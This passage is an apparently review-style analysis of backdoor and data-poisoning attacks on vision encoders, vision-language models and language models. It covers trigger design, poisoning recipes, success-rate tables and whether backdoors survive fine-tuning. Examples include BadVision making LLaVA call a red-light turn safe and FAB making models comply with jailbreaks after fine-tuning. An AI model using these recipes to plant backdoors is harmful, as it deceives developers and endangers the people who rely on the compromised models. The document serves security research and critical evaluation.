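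DRUPE hides the backdoor in feature space, but its trigger is still a visible white square in the photo. Subtle triggers are hard to plant in self-supervised encoders because training makes them less sensitive to small changes in colour or sharpness, and a faint trigger can resemble such a change. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) trains a second network to apply the trigger, with one loss that separates triggered images from ordinarily augmented ones and another that keeps triggered images close to the originals. The conference version reports that the attack was highly effective across five datasets and six self-supervised training methods.

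### Backdoors in vision-language models

All of these attacks target a class label. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to object detection and to outlining individual objects, although, according to the paper, fine-tuning the encoder may weaken its backdoors. Captions and conversations are harder to control because the language model uses much more detail than a classifier. To make the model describe a particular false scene, the attacker has to reproduce that scene's features closely.

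*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents such an attack, called BadVision. The attacker picks a target image, such as a cat on a rug, and alters only the vision encoder. As in TransTroj, the attacker first uses the clean encoder to find a faint universal trigger, limited to changes of at most 8 colour steps. The attacker then trains the encoder to give triggered images the target's features and clean images their original ones.

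BadVision leaves the triggered features clustered, because scattering them, as DRUPE does, would make the false scene less clear. It tries to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. At each training step, it searches for a different perturbation that also makes the features of many images cluster together, and trains the encoder to treat that perturbation as the clean encoder would. This adversarial training makes the backdoor harder to find by searching for triggers.

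In their BadVision attack, Liu and Zhang used 5,000 surrogate photos to alter two encoders, the CLIP model inside LLaVA-1.5 and the EVA model inside MiniGPT-4. They counted a caption as a success if it mentioned the main content of the target image. The attack succeeded on 100% of test images with CLIP and on 98% to 99% with EVA. The backdoor also worked in the larger 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with no further training.

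The fairest baseline is an attack on the unaltered encoder with a universal perturbation. With CLIP, this attack produced the target 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the dataset, so a minority of BadVision's successes may not have needed altered weights. With EVA, its success rate never exceeded 3%.

Success at naming the target doesn't show how badly the models do overall. The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* gives scores for eight benchmarks, including these:

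| Model and task | Original encoder | Backdoored, clean images | Backdoored, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions (CIDEr) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA, general questions (accuracy) | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% |
| LLaVA, "is this object present?" (F1) | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, captions (CIDEr) | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, general questions (accuracy) | 26.8% | 29.0% | 25.6% |
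| MiniGPT-4, "is this object present?" (F1) | 83.0 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

Liu and Zhang report an average relative loss of 77.6% for LLaVA across the eight benchmarks, but the scores in the supplement work out to about 86%. The losses behind either average vary widely. MiniGPT-4 was so poor at general questions that hiding the picture made little difference. LLaVA's F1 score of 1.2 on object questions is less dramatic than it looks. A model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero, and "no" is the right answer for most objects if the model sees only a cat on a rug.

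An answer that describes a false scene can be more harmful than a useless one. In one example, LLaVA received a photo containing the trigger that showed a road junction with a red light, and the target image was an open, tree-lined road. When the user asked whether they could turn left immediately, the model answered that the road was clear and the turn was safe.

BadEncoder had a success rate of only about 2% on CLIP in these tests, but this is weak evidence against the method. LLaVA's caption score also fell from 91.2 to 3.5 on clean images, so the training had ruined the encoder. Jia and colleagues had backdoored a CLIP encoder while losing less than half a point of accuracy with a trained head. Liu and Zhang suggest that the CLIP model tested here has too little capacity to learn BadEncoder's backdoor while keeping its normal abilities. On EVA, BadEncoder succeeded as often as BadVision,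 whose main advantage there was being harder to detect.

An untargeted version of BadVision only pushes features away from their correct values, without producing a false scene. It took two hours to train, compared with eight for the targeted version, and cut LLaVA's accuracy on general questions from 78.5% to 0.5%.

### Backdoors in video segmentation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, attacked SAM2 and four related models. These models accept points, boxes or a complete mask of the object as prompts. The attacker wants the model to return an empty mask for the object whenever the trigger is in view.

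The standard way to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training frames, replace their correct outlines with empty ones and train as usual. This hardly worked on SAM2 with 5% of frames poisoned. To see why, Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared the gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) for clean frames and for the same frames with the trigger. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, so both kinds of frame moved the weights in roughly the same direction and the encoder did not learn to tell them apart. The encoder's attention also stayed on the object instead of the trigger. The user's prompt probably adds to the problem, since it keeps directing the decoder to the real object.

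Their attack, BadVSFM, trains the two parts of the model separately:

1. Only the image encoder changes. Triggered frames move towards the features of a target image that the attacker has chosen, while clean frames keep the features that a clean reference encoder gives them.
2. Only the mask decoder changes. It learns to return the empty outline for triggered frames under every kind of prompt, and to match a clean decoder's output otherwise.

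The gradients for clean and triggered frames then mostly pointed in opposing directions, with an average similarity of −0.214. The table shows results on the DAVIS video collection with a coloured patch as the trigger. Overlap is the mIoU on clean videos, and success is the share of triggered frames with an empty outline.

| Training | Point: overlap | Point: success | Box: overlap | Box: success | Mask: overlap | Mask: success |
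|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 64.2 | 2.1% | 90.2 | 0.0% | 90.9 | 0.0% |
| Standard backdoor | 42.5 | 3.5% | 78.1 | 0.0% | 88.7 | 0.0% |
| Stage 1 only | 38.9 | 94.4% | 72.6 | 94.5% | 86.5 | 39.5% |
| Stage 2 only | 51.2 | 3.9% | 78.4 | 0.0% | 84.7 | 0.0% |
| Both stages | 55.6 | 93.0% | 85.2 | 92.2% | 89.5 | 48.3% |

The attack depends mostly on changes to the encoder. Changing the encoder alone was enough to make objects disappear under point and box prompts, while changing only the decoder had almost no effect. The second stage mainly restores performance on clean videos. The comparison between encoder and decoder is better evidence for the explanation than the gradients are, because gradients measured during a failed attack can't show on their own what caused the failure.

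The attack works less well with mask prompts because the user has already supplied the object's exact outline in the first frame. With mask prompts, the best trigger on SAM2, a faint blended texture, reached a 66.1% success rate. Poisoning 15% of the frames instead of 5% raised the patch's success rate from 48.3% to 74.3%.

Making an object disappear also seems to be easier than replacing it. When the attacker wanted a circle in the middle of the frame, the reported success with point prompts was 42.0%, measured as average overlap with the circle. The 93.0% is a share of frames, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

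A careful user might notice the change in clean performance, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe as close to normal. With point prompts on DAVIS, a score that averages overlap and outline accuracy fell from 52.6 to 37.7. With box prompts on LVOS, the other video collection, overlap rose from 60.7 to 87.5. BadVSFM requires the victim to use the attacker's decoder as well as the encoder, so the attacker has to know the task family.

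### Getting the altered model to a victim

These experiments assume that the victim already uses the attacker's model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that BadEncoder affects only people who get an encoder from an untrusted source, either a dishonest developer or someone who republishes an altered copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might hijack a web address to trick people into downloading the wrong file. *DEFUSE* (2026) adds a case in which the attacker delivers the model to contractors who train models for others. None of these experiments measures how many developers would be deceived in these ways. Many would presumably get CLIP from OpenAI, and an attacker offering a backdoored copy under another name would have to persuade them to choose it over the original.

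The researchers also tested the triggers under easy conditions, adding them to image files by computer. Even the leaf, traffic cone and baseball used as triggers for BadVSFM were computer-generated objects inserted into the frames. According to BadVision's supplement, the attack's faint trigger may not survive the processing that images undergo as they spread online. Another gap is that BadEncoder, TransTroj and BadVision were tested on several kinds of network, including CLIP, but not on DINOv2.

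Zhang and colleagues recommend that trusted publishers digitally sign their models. A signature would expose a copy altered after release, but it would not help if the publisher had planted the backdoor before signing.

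## Experiments that poison pre-training data

An encoder trained and signed by an honest publisher can still contain a backdoor if someone slipped poisoned examples into its training data. This attacker can only add files that a data collector might pick up, and cannot change the weights, choose the loss or watch the training. The experiments here start with the poisoned examples already in the training set and measure what the finished encoder does, not how easily an attacker could plant the examples on the real web.

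### Poisoned captions

CLIP trains on captions rather than class labels, so an attacker can poison its training data by falsifying captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pasted a small checkerboard onto many different photos and gave each one a caption about the target class, such as basketball. Since the checkerboard is all the photos have in common and their captions share only the mention of basketball, the model can most easily match every photo with its caption by learning to associate the checkerboard with basketball.

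The loss only requires the image and caption embeddings to end up close together, so training could also move the caption's embedding and leave the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis made this less likely by using many different captions from the training set, because moving all their embeddings is harder than changing how the image encoder responds to one pattern.

"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, a checkerboard trigger covering about 0.5% of the image produced the target class about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The paper also used just three poisoned pairs to make the model misclassify one particular photo, which worked 40% of the time, but that figure does not apply to backdoors.

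Some models' backdoors worked in zero-shot classification but not after Carlini and Terzis trained a linear head on the features. They couldn't explain this. The 50% figure may therefore not hold for a victim who uses linear probing.

*CleanCLIP* (2023) reports that the recipe works equally well with other triggers, including a blended pattern and a slight warp of the image. Later attacks optimise the trigger. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a clean CLIP to search for a patch that already moves images towards both the text "banana" and real photos of bananas. Planting the backdoor then requires only small changes to the weights. They assume that the attacker controls the training, as in BadEncoder, and mention data poisoning only as a variant.

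Its successor, *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), uses a small QR code as the trigger. It inserts the target phrase into the original caption instead of replacing it, so the pair looks less suspicious. It also selects the pairs to poison one at a time, to bring their average caption embedding as close as possible to the target's. The paper reports 99.99% success with 0.3% of the data poisoned, and 65% in physical tests. Some parts of the method, such as a penalty on changes to important weights, require control of training, so these figures may not apply to an attacker who can only add data.

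### Images without captions

SimCLR and similar methods train a model to match two random crops of the same image. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch onto pictures of one class, such as Rottweilers, so that the patch appeared only with that class. They poisoned 650 of the roughly 130,000 images (0.5%) in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

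Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, offer a simplified model of why this can work. Suppose the features of a picture x with trigger r are a mixture, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r). Write x⁺ and r⁺ for the same picture and trigger in the second crop. The similarity that training tries to increase is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

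Only the last term links the trigger to the Rottweiler. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when the two contribute equally but about 0.05 when the trigger makes up 95% of the mixture. In Li and colleagues' experiments, making the trigger stronger raised the success rate to 100% and then lowered it to zero, as this model predicts.

The other two terms help explain why image-only poisoning was weak at first. Training can increase the similarity by matching dog with dog and patch with patch, without linking the dog to the patch. When the poisoned image is instead paired with a caption about the target, the encoder can match the trigger only with the target.

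Saha and colleagues counted false positives, the triggered test images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class. With the pre-training method MoCo v2, the average was 461 out of 4,950, or 9%, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. The count ranged from 96 to 1,480 depending on the target class and trigger. With BYOL, another method that matches two crops, the average was 29%. The attack barely affected Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that don't match crops. It also had little effect on MAE, which doesn't match crops either. However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole MAE model but trained only a head on the others, so fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor.

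Cropping can also cut off or distort a patch. Li and colleagues' attack, CTRL, strengthens certain frequencies in the image's colour channels. This adds a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so every crop contains some of it. With 1% of the images poisoned, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. The paper's abstract reports 99%, but that figure is for CIFAR-10 and requires a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images.

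CorruptEncoder, the attack that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, exploits random cropping. The attacker cuts out the target object and pastes it next to the trigger on an unrelated background. If one random crop contains only part of the object and the other contains only the trigger, training directly pulls their representations together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues calculated that this is most likely when the background is about twice as wide as the object, the object is in a corner, and the trigger is in the middle of the remaining space.

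Saha and colleagues had tested a superficially similar idea by letting the trigger appear in only one of the two crops. False positives fell from 461 to 52. But both crops still came from a picture of the target class, so the encoder could match them using the dog and ignore the trigger. In CorruptEncoder's useful pairs, the crop with the trigger contains no dog, which probably explains the different result.

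Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the attacks using MoCo v2, poisoning 650 images each time. They trained a linear head for each task. The baseline was at most 1.5%.

| Victim's task | Saha and colleagues' attack | CTRL | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same 100 classes as in pre-training | 5.5% | 28.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 other classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
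| Flowers | 1.0% | 18.0% | 89.0% |

CorruptEncoder needed three pictures of the target class, while the other two attacks used 650. Turning off random cropping cut CorruptEncoder's success rate from 89.9% to 2%, which supports the explanation, but it also halved the encoder's clean accuracy.

### Noisy Alignment

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, asked why poisoning still did worse than attacks that control the training, such as BadEncoder. BadEncoder pulls the features v of a triggered photo towards the features u of a reference image. If u has length 1, then v splits into a part along u, of length a, and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is

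$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

Training can increase the similarity by making a larger, which Chen, Gui and colleagues call alignment, or by making v⊥ smaller, which they call noise compression. For a photo of a panda with a trigger, v⊥ contains the encoder's features for the panda and the trees. If a is 0.6 and v⊥ has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving v⊥ raises it to 0.83 with a unchanged. They argue that earlier poisoning attacks achieved only alignment, so the panda's features could still outweigh the trigger.

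The algebra alone doesn't establish this, because contrastive methods usually scale every feature vector to the same length, so increasing a automatically shrinks v⊥. The practical difference comes from the training examples, since an encoder learns to ignore a panda next to the trigger only if some poisoned examples show the trigger on photos of pandas or other unrelated things.

A more direct test paired a triggered photo with a reference image during training, as if they were two crops of one picture. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, about as often as BadEncoder. This result shows that such pairs are enough to plant a strong backdoor, but an attacker who can only add files cannot choose which images are paired.

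Noisy Alignment approximates them with a single image:

1. Take an ordinary photo and paste the trigger in its centre.
2. Place it next to a reference picture of the target class, with both the same size and no gap between them.
3. Choose at random whether the reference goes on the left, right, top or bottom.
4. Add the combined image to the training data.

The attack works best when one crop falls inside the triggered photo and includes the whole trigger, while the other falls inside the reference picture. Chen, Gui and colleagues proved that this layout maximises the probability of getting such a pair, assuming square crops and photos. They tested the attack on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images and a linear head.

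| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder (controls training) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

BLTO trains a network to generate its trigger. The trigger looks so much like the target class that it often works even on an unpoisoned encoder. Subtracting the success rate on that encoder reduces BLTO's attack success rate on BYOL from 77.6% to 47.1%. With this correction, Noisy Alignment beats the best earlier poisoning attack by 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points.

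These gains are uncertain because results for earlier attacks differ widely between papers. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues' counts give a success rate of about 9% for their attack, while the Noisy Alignment paper reports 50.9%. CorruptEncoder's paper reports 96.2%, which would put it ahead of Noisy Alignment's 84.8%. The studies used different target classes and trained their classifier heads differently, and success rates vary widely between classes. Noisy Alignment also used about 650 reference pictures, while CorruptEncoder used only a handful, so part of Noisy Alignment's advantage may come from having more examples of the target.

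Chen, Gui and colleagues also trained CLIP on 50,000 captioned images, 250 of them poisoned (0.5%, although the paper prints 0.05%). The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when they put the trigger on pictures of the target class with matching captions, and 100% of the time when they put it on unrelated photos with the same captions. This comparison is the best evidence for their explanation, since the main difference is what surrounds the trigger. Carlini and Terzis had essentially used the second method in 2021, which may be another reason image-text poisoning worked well from the beginning.

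### Poisoning compared with altering the weights

| | Altering weights (BadEncoder) | Poisoning image-text pairs | Poisoning images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The encoder's weights, and a victim who downloads the altered copy | A way to get captioned images into the training set | A way to get images into the training set |
| Poisoned examples in the publisher's data | None | 300 of 3 million for about 50% success | About 650 of 130,000 for 65% to 97% (Noisy Alignment) |
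| Knowledge of the target | One or more pictures of the class | The name of the class and captions that mention it | From three to several hundred pictures of the class |
| Can test before release | Yes | No | No |

The main advantage of poisoning is that it can reach people who use only trusted publishers. It is less precise than altering the weights, because the attacker can't measure the result and keep making changes until the backdoor works. They get one attempt at a training run whose settings they don't know.

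Poisoned models also tend to misclassify triggered images into a group of related classes instead of one exact class. Saha and colleagues targeted Rottweilers in the 1,000-class ImageNet, and the five classes that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds. Li and colleagues targeted trucks, and when the victim's task had no truck class, the model tended to classify triggered images as buses, pickup trucks or trains. This could help an attacker who can guess only roughly what the victim will classify.

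Poisoning is much less effective without a target. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on a random 5% of all images, ten times as many as in their targeted attack, but accuracy on triggered images fell only from 46.6% to 41.7%. Unlike NeuBA, the poisoning attacks in this section have to use a concept from the images or captions, so they mostly belong in the target-class row for attacker knowledge.

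### From small training runs to the web

CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs, over 130 times as many as Carlini and Terzis used in their backdoor tests. An attacker would have to place 40,000 poisoned pairs in CLIP's training data if the attack requires 0.01% of the dataset, but only 300 if the number required doesn't grow with the dataset.

Carlini and Terzis tested this by fixing the number of poisoned pairs and varying the size of the dataset. With 300 pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong with 50,000 training examples and with 3 million. With 75 pairs, it held up to 1 million examples and weakened at 2 million. The required number therefore stays constant over a wide range of dataset sizes but seems to grow eventually. If poisoned pairs must make up about 0.0075% of the data, as the test with 75 pairs suggests, CLIP would need about 30,000 of them, so the plausible range runs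 from about 300 to 30,000.

To save computing time, the experiments measured how similar the features of triggered images were to one another, not how often the images got the target label. By this measure, larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. Current encoders are much larger, so they might be even easier to attack.

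There is weaker evidence that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough for image-only training. With 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues made the model classify 9% of triggered images from other classes as Rottweilers. On the full ImageNet, which is ten times as large, they poisoned twice as many images and the rate fell to 2%. The model classified some triggered images as other dog breeds, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but the trigger clearly became less reliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder kept working across ImageNet subsets of different sizes. At CorruptEncoder's usual poisoning rate of 0.5%, an attack on DINOv2's 142 million training images would need 710,000 poisoned images, which would also have to get through the dataset's curation.

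The newer attacks have not been tested on larger datasets than Carlini and Terzis used. BadCLIP++ selects its poisoned examples from 500,000 pairs, and Noisy Alignment's experiments used at most about 130,000 images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) still takes its attack setup from Carlini and Terzis. Chen, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned public CLIP and SigLIP models, already trained at web scale, on poisoned pairs, and their attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. This is a realistic threat to someone who fine-tunes a public encoder on scraped data, but a model learns a few hundred poisoned pairs much more easily from a small fine-tuning set than from a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs.

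## Experiments on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

In most of the backdoor experiments so far, the victim froze the encoder and trained only a head. Many victims train the whole model, and a common objection to this research is that doing so erases the backdoor. Good evidence supports the objection, but several newer attacks are designed with fine-tuning in mind, and some become active only because of it.

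### How fine-tuning erases a backdoor

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, described an attack called Latent Backdoor that depends on frozen layers. It targets a class that the published model doesn't have yet, such as a particular politician in a face-recognition network. The attacker works in four steps:

1. Retrain the network with some photos of the politician added as a new class.
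2. Compute a small square pattern that moves any photo's features at a chosen layer towards the politician's.
3. Alter the weights up to that layer so that the two sets of features nearly match.
4. Put the original output layer back, which removes the politician from the list of classes.

A victim who freezes these layers and adds the politician as a class completes the backdoor. The frozen layers produce almost the same features for triggered photos as for photos of the politician, so the trainable layers can hardly distinguish the two. With at most 50 pictures of the target class, the attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time in recognition tasks for digits, traffic signs, faces and irises.

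Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in layer 14 of a 16-layer face-recognition network. The attack's success rate fell to 0% (from 99%, according to Jin and colleagues) when the victim trained any earlier layer. Training every layer is therefore a defence, but it also lowered the victim's accuracy because there were too few photos for so many weights. An attacker can also publish instructions on which layers to freeze. Google's and Facebook's tutorials at the time suggested training only the last layer.

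Clean training images don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the victim's loss directly penalises the backdoor. Fine-tuning erases it as a side effect, because clean and triggered images pass through the same weights. Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how far these weights can move. For T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the distance is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{L}\left((1+\eta L)^T-1\right)$$

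where γ is the size of the first gradient and L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. When ηLT is small, this is about γηT. If γ is 2 and η is 0.0001, then 1,000 steps can move the weights by about 0.2, and a learning rate ten times as high could move them by about 2. "Full fine-tuning" can therefore mean anything from a slight adjustment to a thorough rewrite.

A high learning rate can erase a backdoor quickly. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a whole BadEncoder model at the learning rate used in pre-training. One pass through the STL10 training photos cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%, close to the 10.4% that Jia and colleagues had measured without a backdoor.

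Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor completely. Sha and colleagues found that a BadNets backdoor still worked 22.1% of the time after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* reports a success rate of 18.2% after the victim trained the convolutional layers as well as the head. In another test, Sha and colleagues cut a backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, then planted it again with new poisoned data. This took two passes, compared with seven for a model that had never had the backdoor, which suggests that the weights still held traces of it.

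Training can't overwrite a backdoor built into the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) adapted a classifier for German traffic signs to Belgian ones. Fine-tuning slowly removed a BadNets backdoor, and one pass removed a backdoor written by hand into the weights, but the structural backdoor remained. But training sometimes changed the class this backdoor produced, so the attacker could not rely on getting a particular label.

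### Using fine-tuning to activate a backdoor

TransTroj survived full fine-tuning because its trigger resembled natural features of the target class. Other attackers try to make the victim's training do part of the work. A training example's gradient determines how it changes the weights, and *Hibernated Backdoor* (2022) describes a way to make clean examples change them in a direction that also teaches the backdoor. The attacker repeats three steps:

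1. Train on clean images.
2. Adjust the weights so that the gradients of clean images carry as much information as possible about those of triggered images with the target label.
3. Train on triggered images with their correct labels, which suppresses the backdoor.

On handwritten digits, this attack's trigger worked 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 98.2% afterwards. Unlike Latent Backdoor, the attack became more successful as the victim trained more layers. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, the success rates of three ordinary backdoors fell to between 19% and 23%.

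A second version activates only after fine-tuning on a particular kind of data, here images of digits with white borders. The attack's success rate stayed below 5% when such images made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, but reached 99.8% when they made up all of it. A buyer could therefore fine-tune a test copy on other data, search it for backdoors and find nothing. However, this was an easier test than adapting an encoder to a new task, because the attacker had data similar to the victim's and the model kept the same classes throughout.

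In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used a more direct method, called FAB, on language models. At each training step, the attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps, measures how strongly the copy shows the unwanted behaviour, and uses the resulting gradient to update the original. A second loss term encourages the behaviour under random changes to the weights, and a third keeps the released model's output close to normal. FAB needs no trigger in the input because fine-tuning activates the behaviour.

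One FAB model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of jailbreak attempts before fine-tuning and 55% to 95% afterwards, depending on the victim's data. The rate for an ordinary version of the same model rose from 4.4% to between 11% and 43%, so the attack did not cause all of the increase. Another version of the attack, which made models insert advertisements, had a success rate of 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics but less than 1% after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tests only covered models of up to 3 billion parameters and that simulating the victim's training takes a lot of computation.

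### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues published Poison-then-Hide in November 2026. They wanted a backdoor in a vision encoder that would be inactive at release and return after the victim had trained all the weights on clean data for a new task. The attacker first fine-tunes ten copies of a clean model on surrogate data, then searches for a faint trigger δ, limited to 8 colour steps, that minimises

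$$-\log\big(1-p_0(t\mid x+\delta)\big)-\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(t\mid x+\delta)$$

averaged over images. Here t is the target class, p₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and p_k is the probability from the k-th of K fine-tuned copies. The trigger should do nothing to the original model but produce the target in all the copies.

Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the surrogate data, adding the trigger and the target label to 5% of the images. The encoder learns the backdoor together with a task like the victim's, while other loss terms keep it close to the original encoder. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder until some other class scores at least 2 higher than the target class on triggered images, and then releases it.

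Jin and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2. The victims' tasks were reading house numbers, sorting aerial photos from the RESISC dataset into 45 classes (with "parking lot" as the target) and finding tumours on microscope slides (with "no tumour" as the target). They compared the attack with Latent Backdoor, Hibernated Backdoor, NeuBA and a version of FAB adapted to images. The table gives attack success before and after full fine-tuning when attacker and victim had separate images from the same source.

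| Attack | Aerial photos, ResNet-50 | Aerial photos, CLIP | Tumour slides, ResNet-50 | Tumour slides, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.0%, 87.1% | 6.1%, 60.4% | 57.6%, 97.8% | 12.9%, 73.3% |
| FAB | 97.3%, 22.4% | 100.0%, 2.0% | 63.3%, 97.4% | 100.0%, 59.9% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0%, 12.3% | 2.1%, 2.1% | 83.3%, 97.3% | 54.7%, 53.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3%, 2.3% | 0.7%, 1.9% | 55.5%, 50.7% | 46.1%, 49.4% |
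| NeuBA (any wrong answer) | 97.8%, 7.5% | 98.1%, 9.3% | 53.5%, 0.9% | 46.8%, 0.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average advantage of 64% for their attack, Poison-then-Hide, but the advantage depends heavily on the task. Poison-then-Hide was far ahead on aerial photos, while three attacks performed almost equally on tumour slides with the ResNet-50. On house numbers, Poison-then-Hide reached 54.1%, compared with 53.8% for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.3% for FAB. Latent Backdoor needs frozen layers, so it was also tested outside the conditions it was designed for.

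The figures before fine-tuning are weaker evidence that the backdoor was inactive, because the released ResNet-50 classified only 2.1% of clean aerial photos correctly, about chance level. A model that can't recognise parking lots would rarely predict "parking lot" even if its features still responded strongly to the trigger.

Backdoors seem more likely to survive fine-tuning when the model learns the real task alongside them. Jin and colleagues compared checkpoints from the poisoning stage, and those with higher task accuracy tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Learning the task isn't enough by itself, since Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on aerial photos before fine-tuning but only 12.3% attack success afterwards. Survival also depended on the trigger. Random noise and a wave pattern worked during poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased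 their effect.

The optimised trigger might also succeed partly because it acts as a universal perturbation, which would work without the altered weights. The attacker chose it because it fooled fine-tuned copies of a clean model. The clearest test would be to fine-tune an unaltered encoder as the victim did and check whether the trigger fools it too.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that the weights do matter. When the victim's training data included clean, correctly labelled versions of all 919 images that the attacker had poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0%. If the perturbation worked on any fine-tuned model, there would be no obvious reason for it to fail here. With a quarter of the images included, the success rate averaged 46.7% but varied greatly between runs. An attacker who poisons popular public images therefore risks the victim erasing the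 backdoor by training on clean copies. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why the backdoor returns.

### Flip rate and data from other sources

Jin and colleagues' stricter measure of success, the flip rate, is

$$\frac{\text{non-target images that get the target label only with the trigger}}{\text{all non-target images}}$$

In tumour detection on slides, Latent Backdoor had an ordinary success rate of 57.0% but a flip rate of 1.9%. If 500 of 1,000 slides showed tumours, the classifier would label 570 triggered slides "no tumour", but the trigger would have changed its answer on only about 9 of the 500 tumour slides. Most of the 570 would be healthy slides, and others would be tumours that the classifier, which was 83% accurate, had missed even without the trigger. The flip rate's denominator includes those missed tumours, so the rate can reach 100% only if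 the classifier catches every tumour without the trigger.

Jin and colleagues used both measures in two harder tests. In the first, the attacker's and victim's data came from the same collection, but the victim trained on slides from three hospitals and the test slides came from a fourth. In the second, the attacker used aerial photos from RESISC and the victim trained on a different collection, UC Merced, which also has a parking-lot class.

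| Encoder and task | Poison-then-Hide, ordinary success | Poison-then-Hide, flip rate | Best flip rate of an older targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new hospital | 91.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| DINOv2, new hospital | 71.5% | 40.5% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50, UC Merced | 94.1% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP, UC Merced | 61.0% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2, UC Merced | 55.8% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

The two measures differ most on tumour slides, which have only two classes. On UC Merced, the trigger changed many answers even though the attacker had no photos from it. The DINOv2 results help cover what BadEncoder, TransTroj and BadVision left out.

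Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has to guess the task and the target class, and their digit experiment shows that an attacker who guesses the class correctly can still fail if the victim's images look too different from the attacker's. The attacker prepared the encoder with photos of house numbers, targeting the digit 2. The flip rate was 45.2% when the victim also used house numbers. It fell to 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, although the classes were the same and the classifier was 99.4% accurate.

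The amount of data matters less. The attack on house numbers still succeeded 55.3% of the time with 3,000 surrogate images, about 1/200 the size of the victim's training set.

### Adapting only a few weights

In Jin and colleagues' only LoRA run, on images of house numbers, Poison-then-Hide succeeded 55.0% of the time, about the same as with full fine-tuning. LoRA changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so it could have failed to activate the dormant backdoor.

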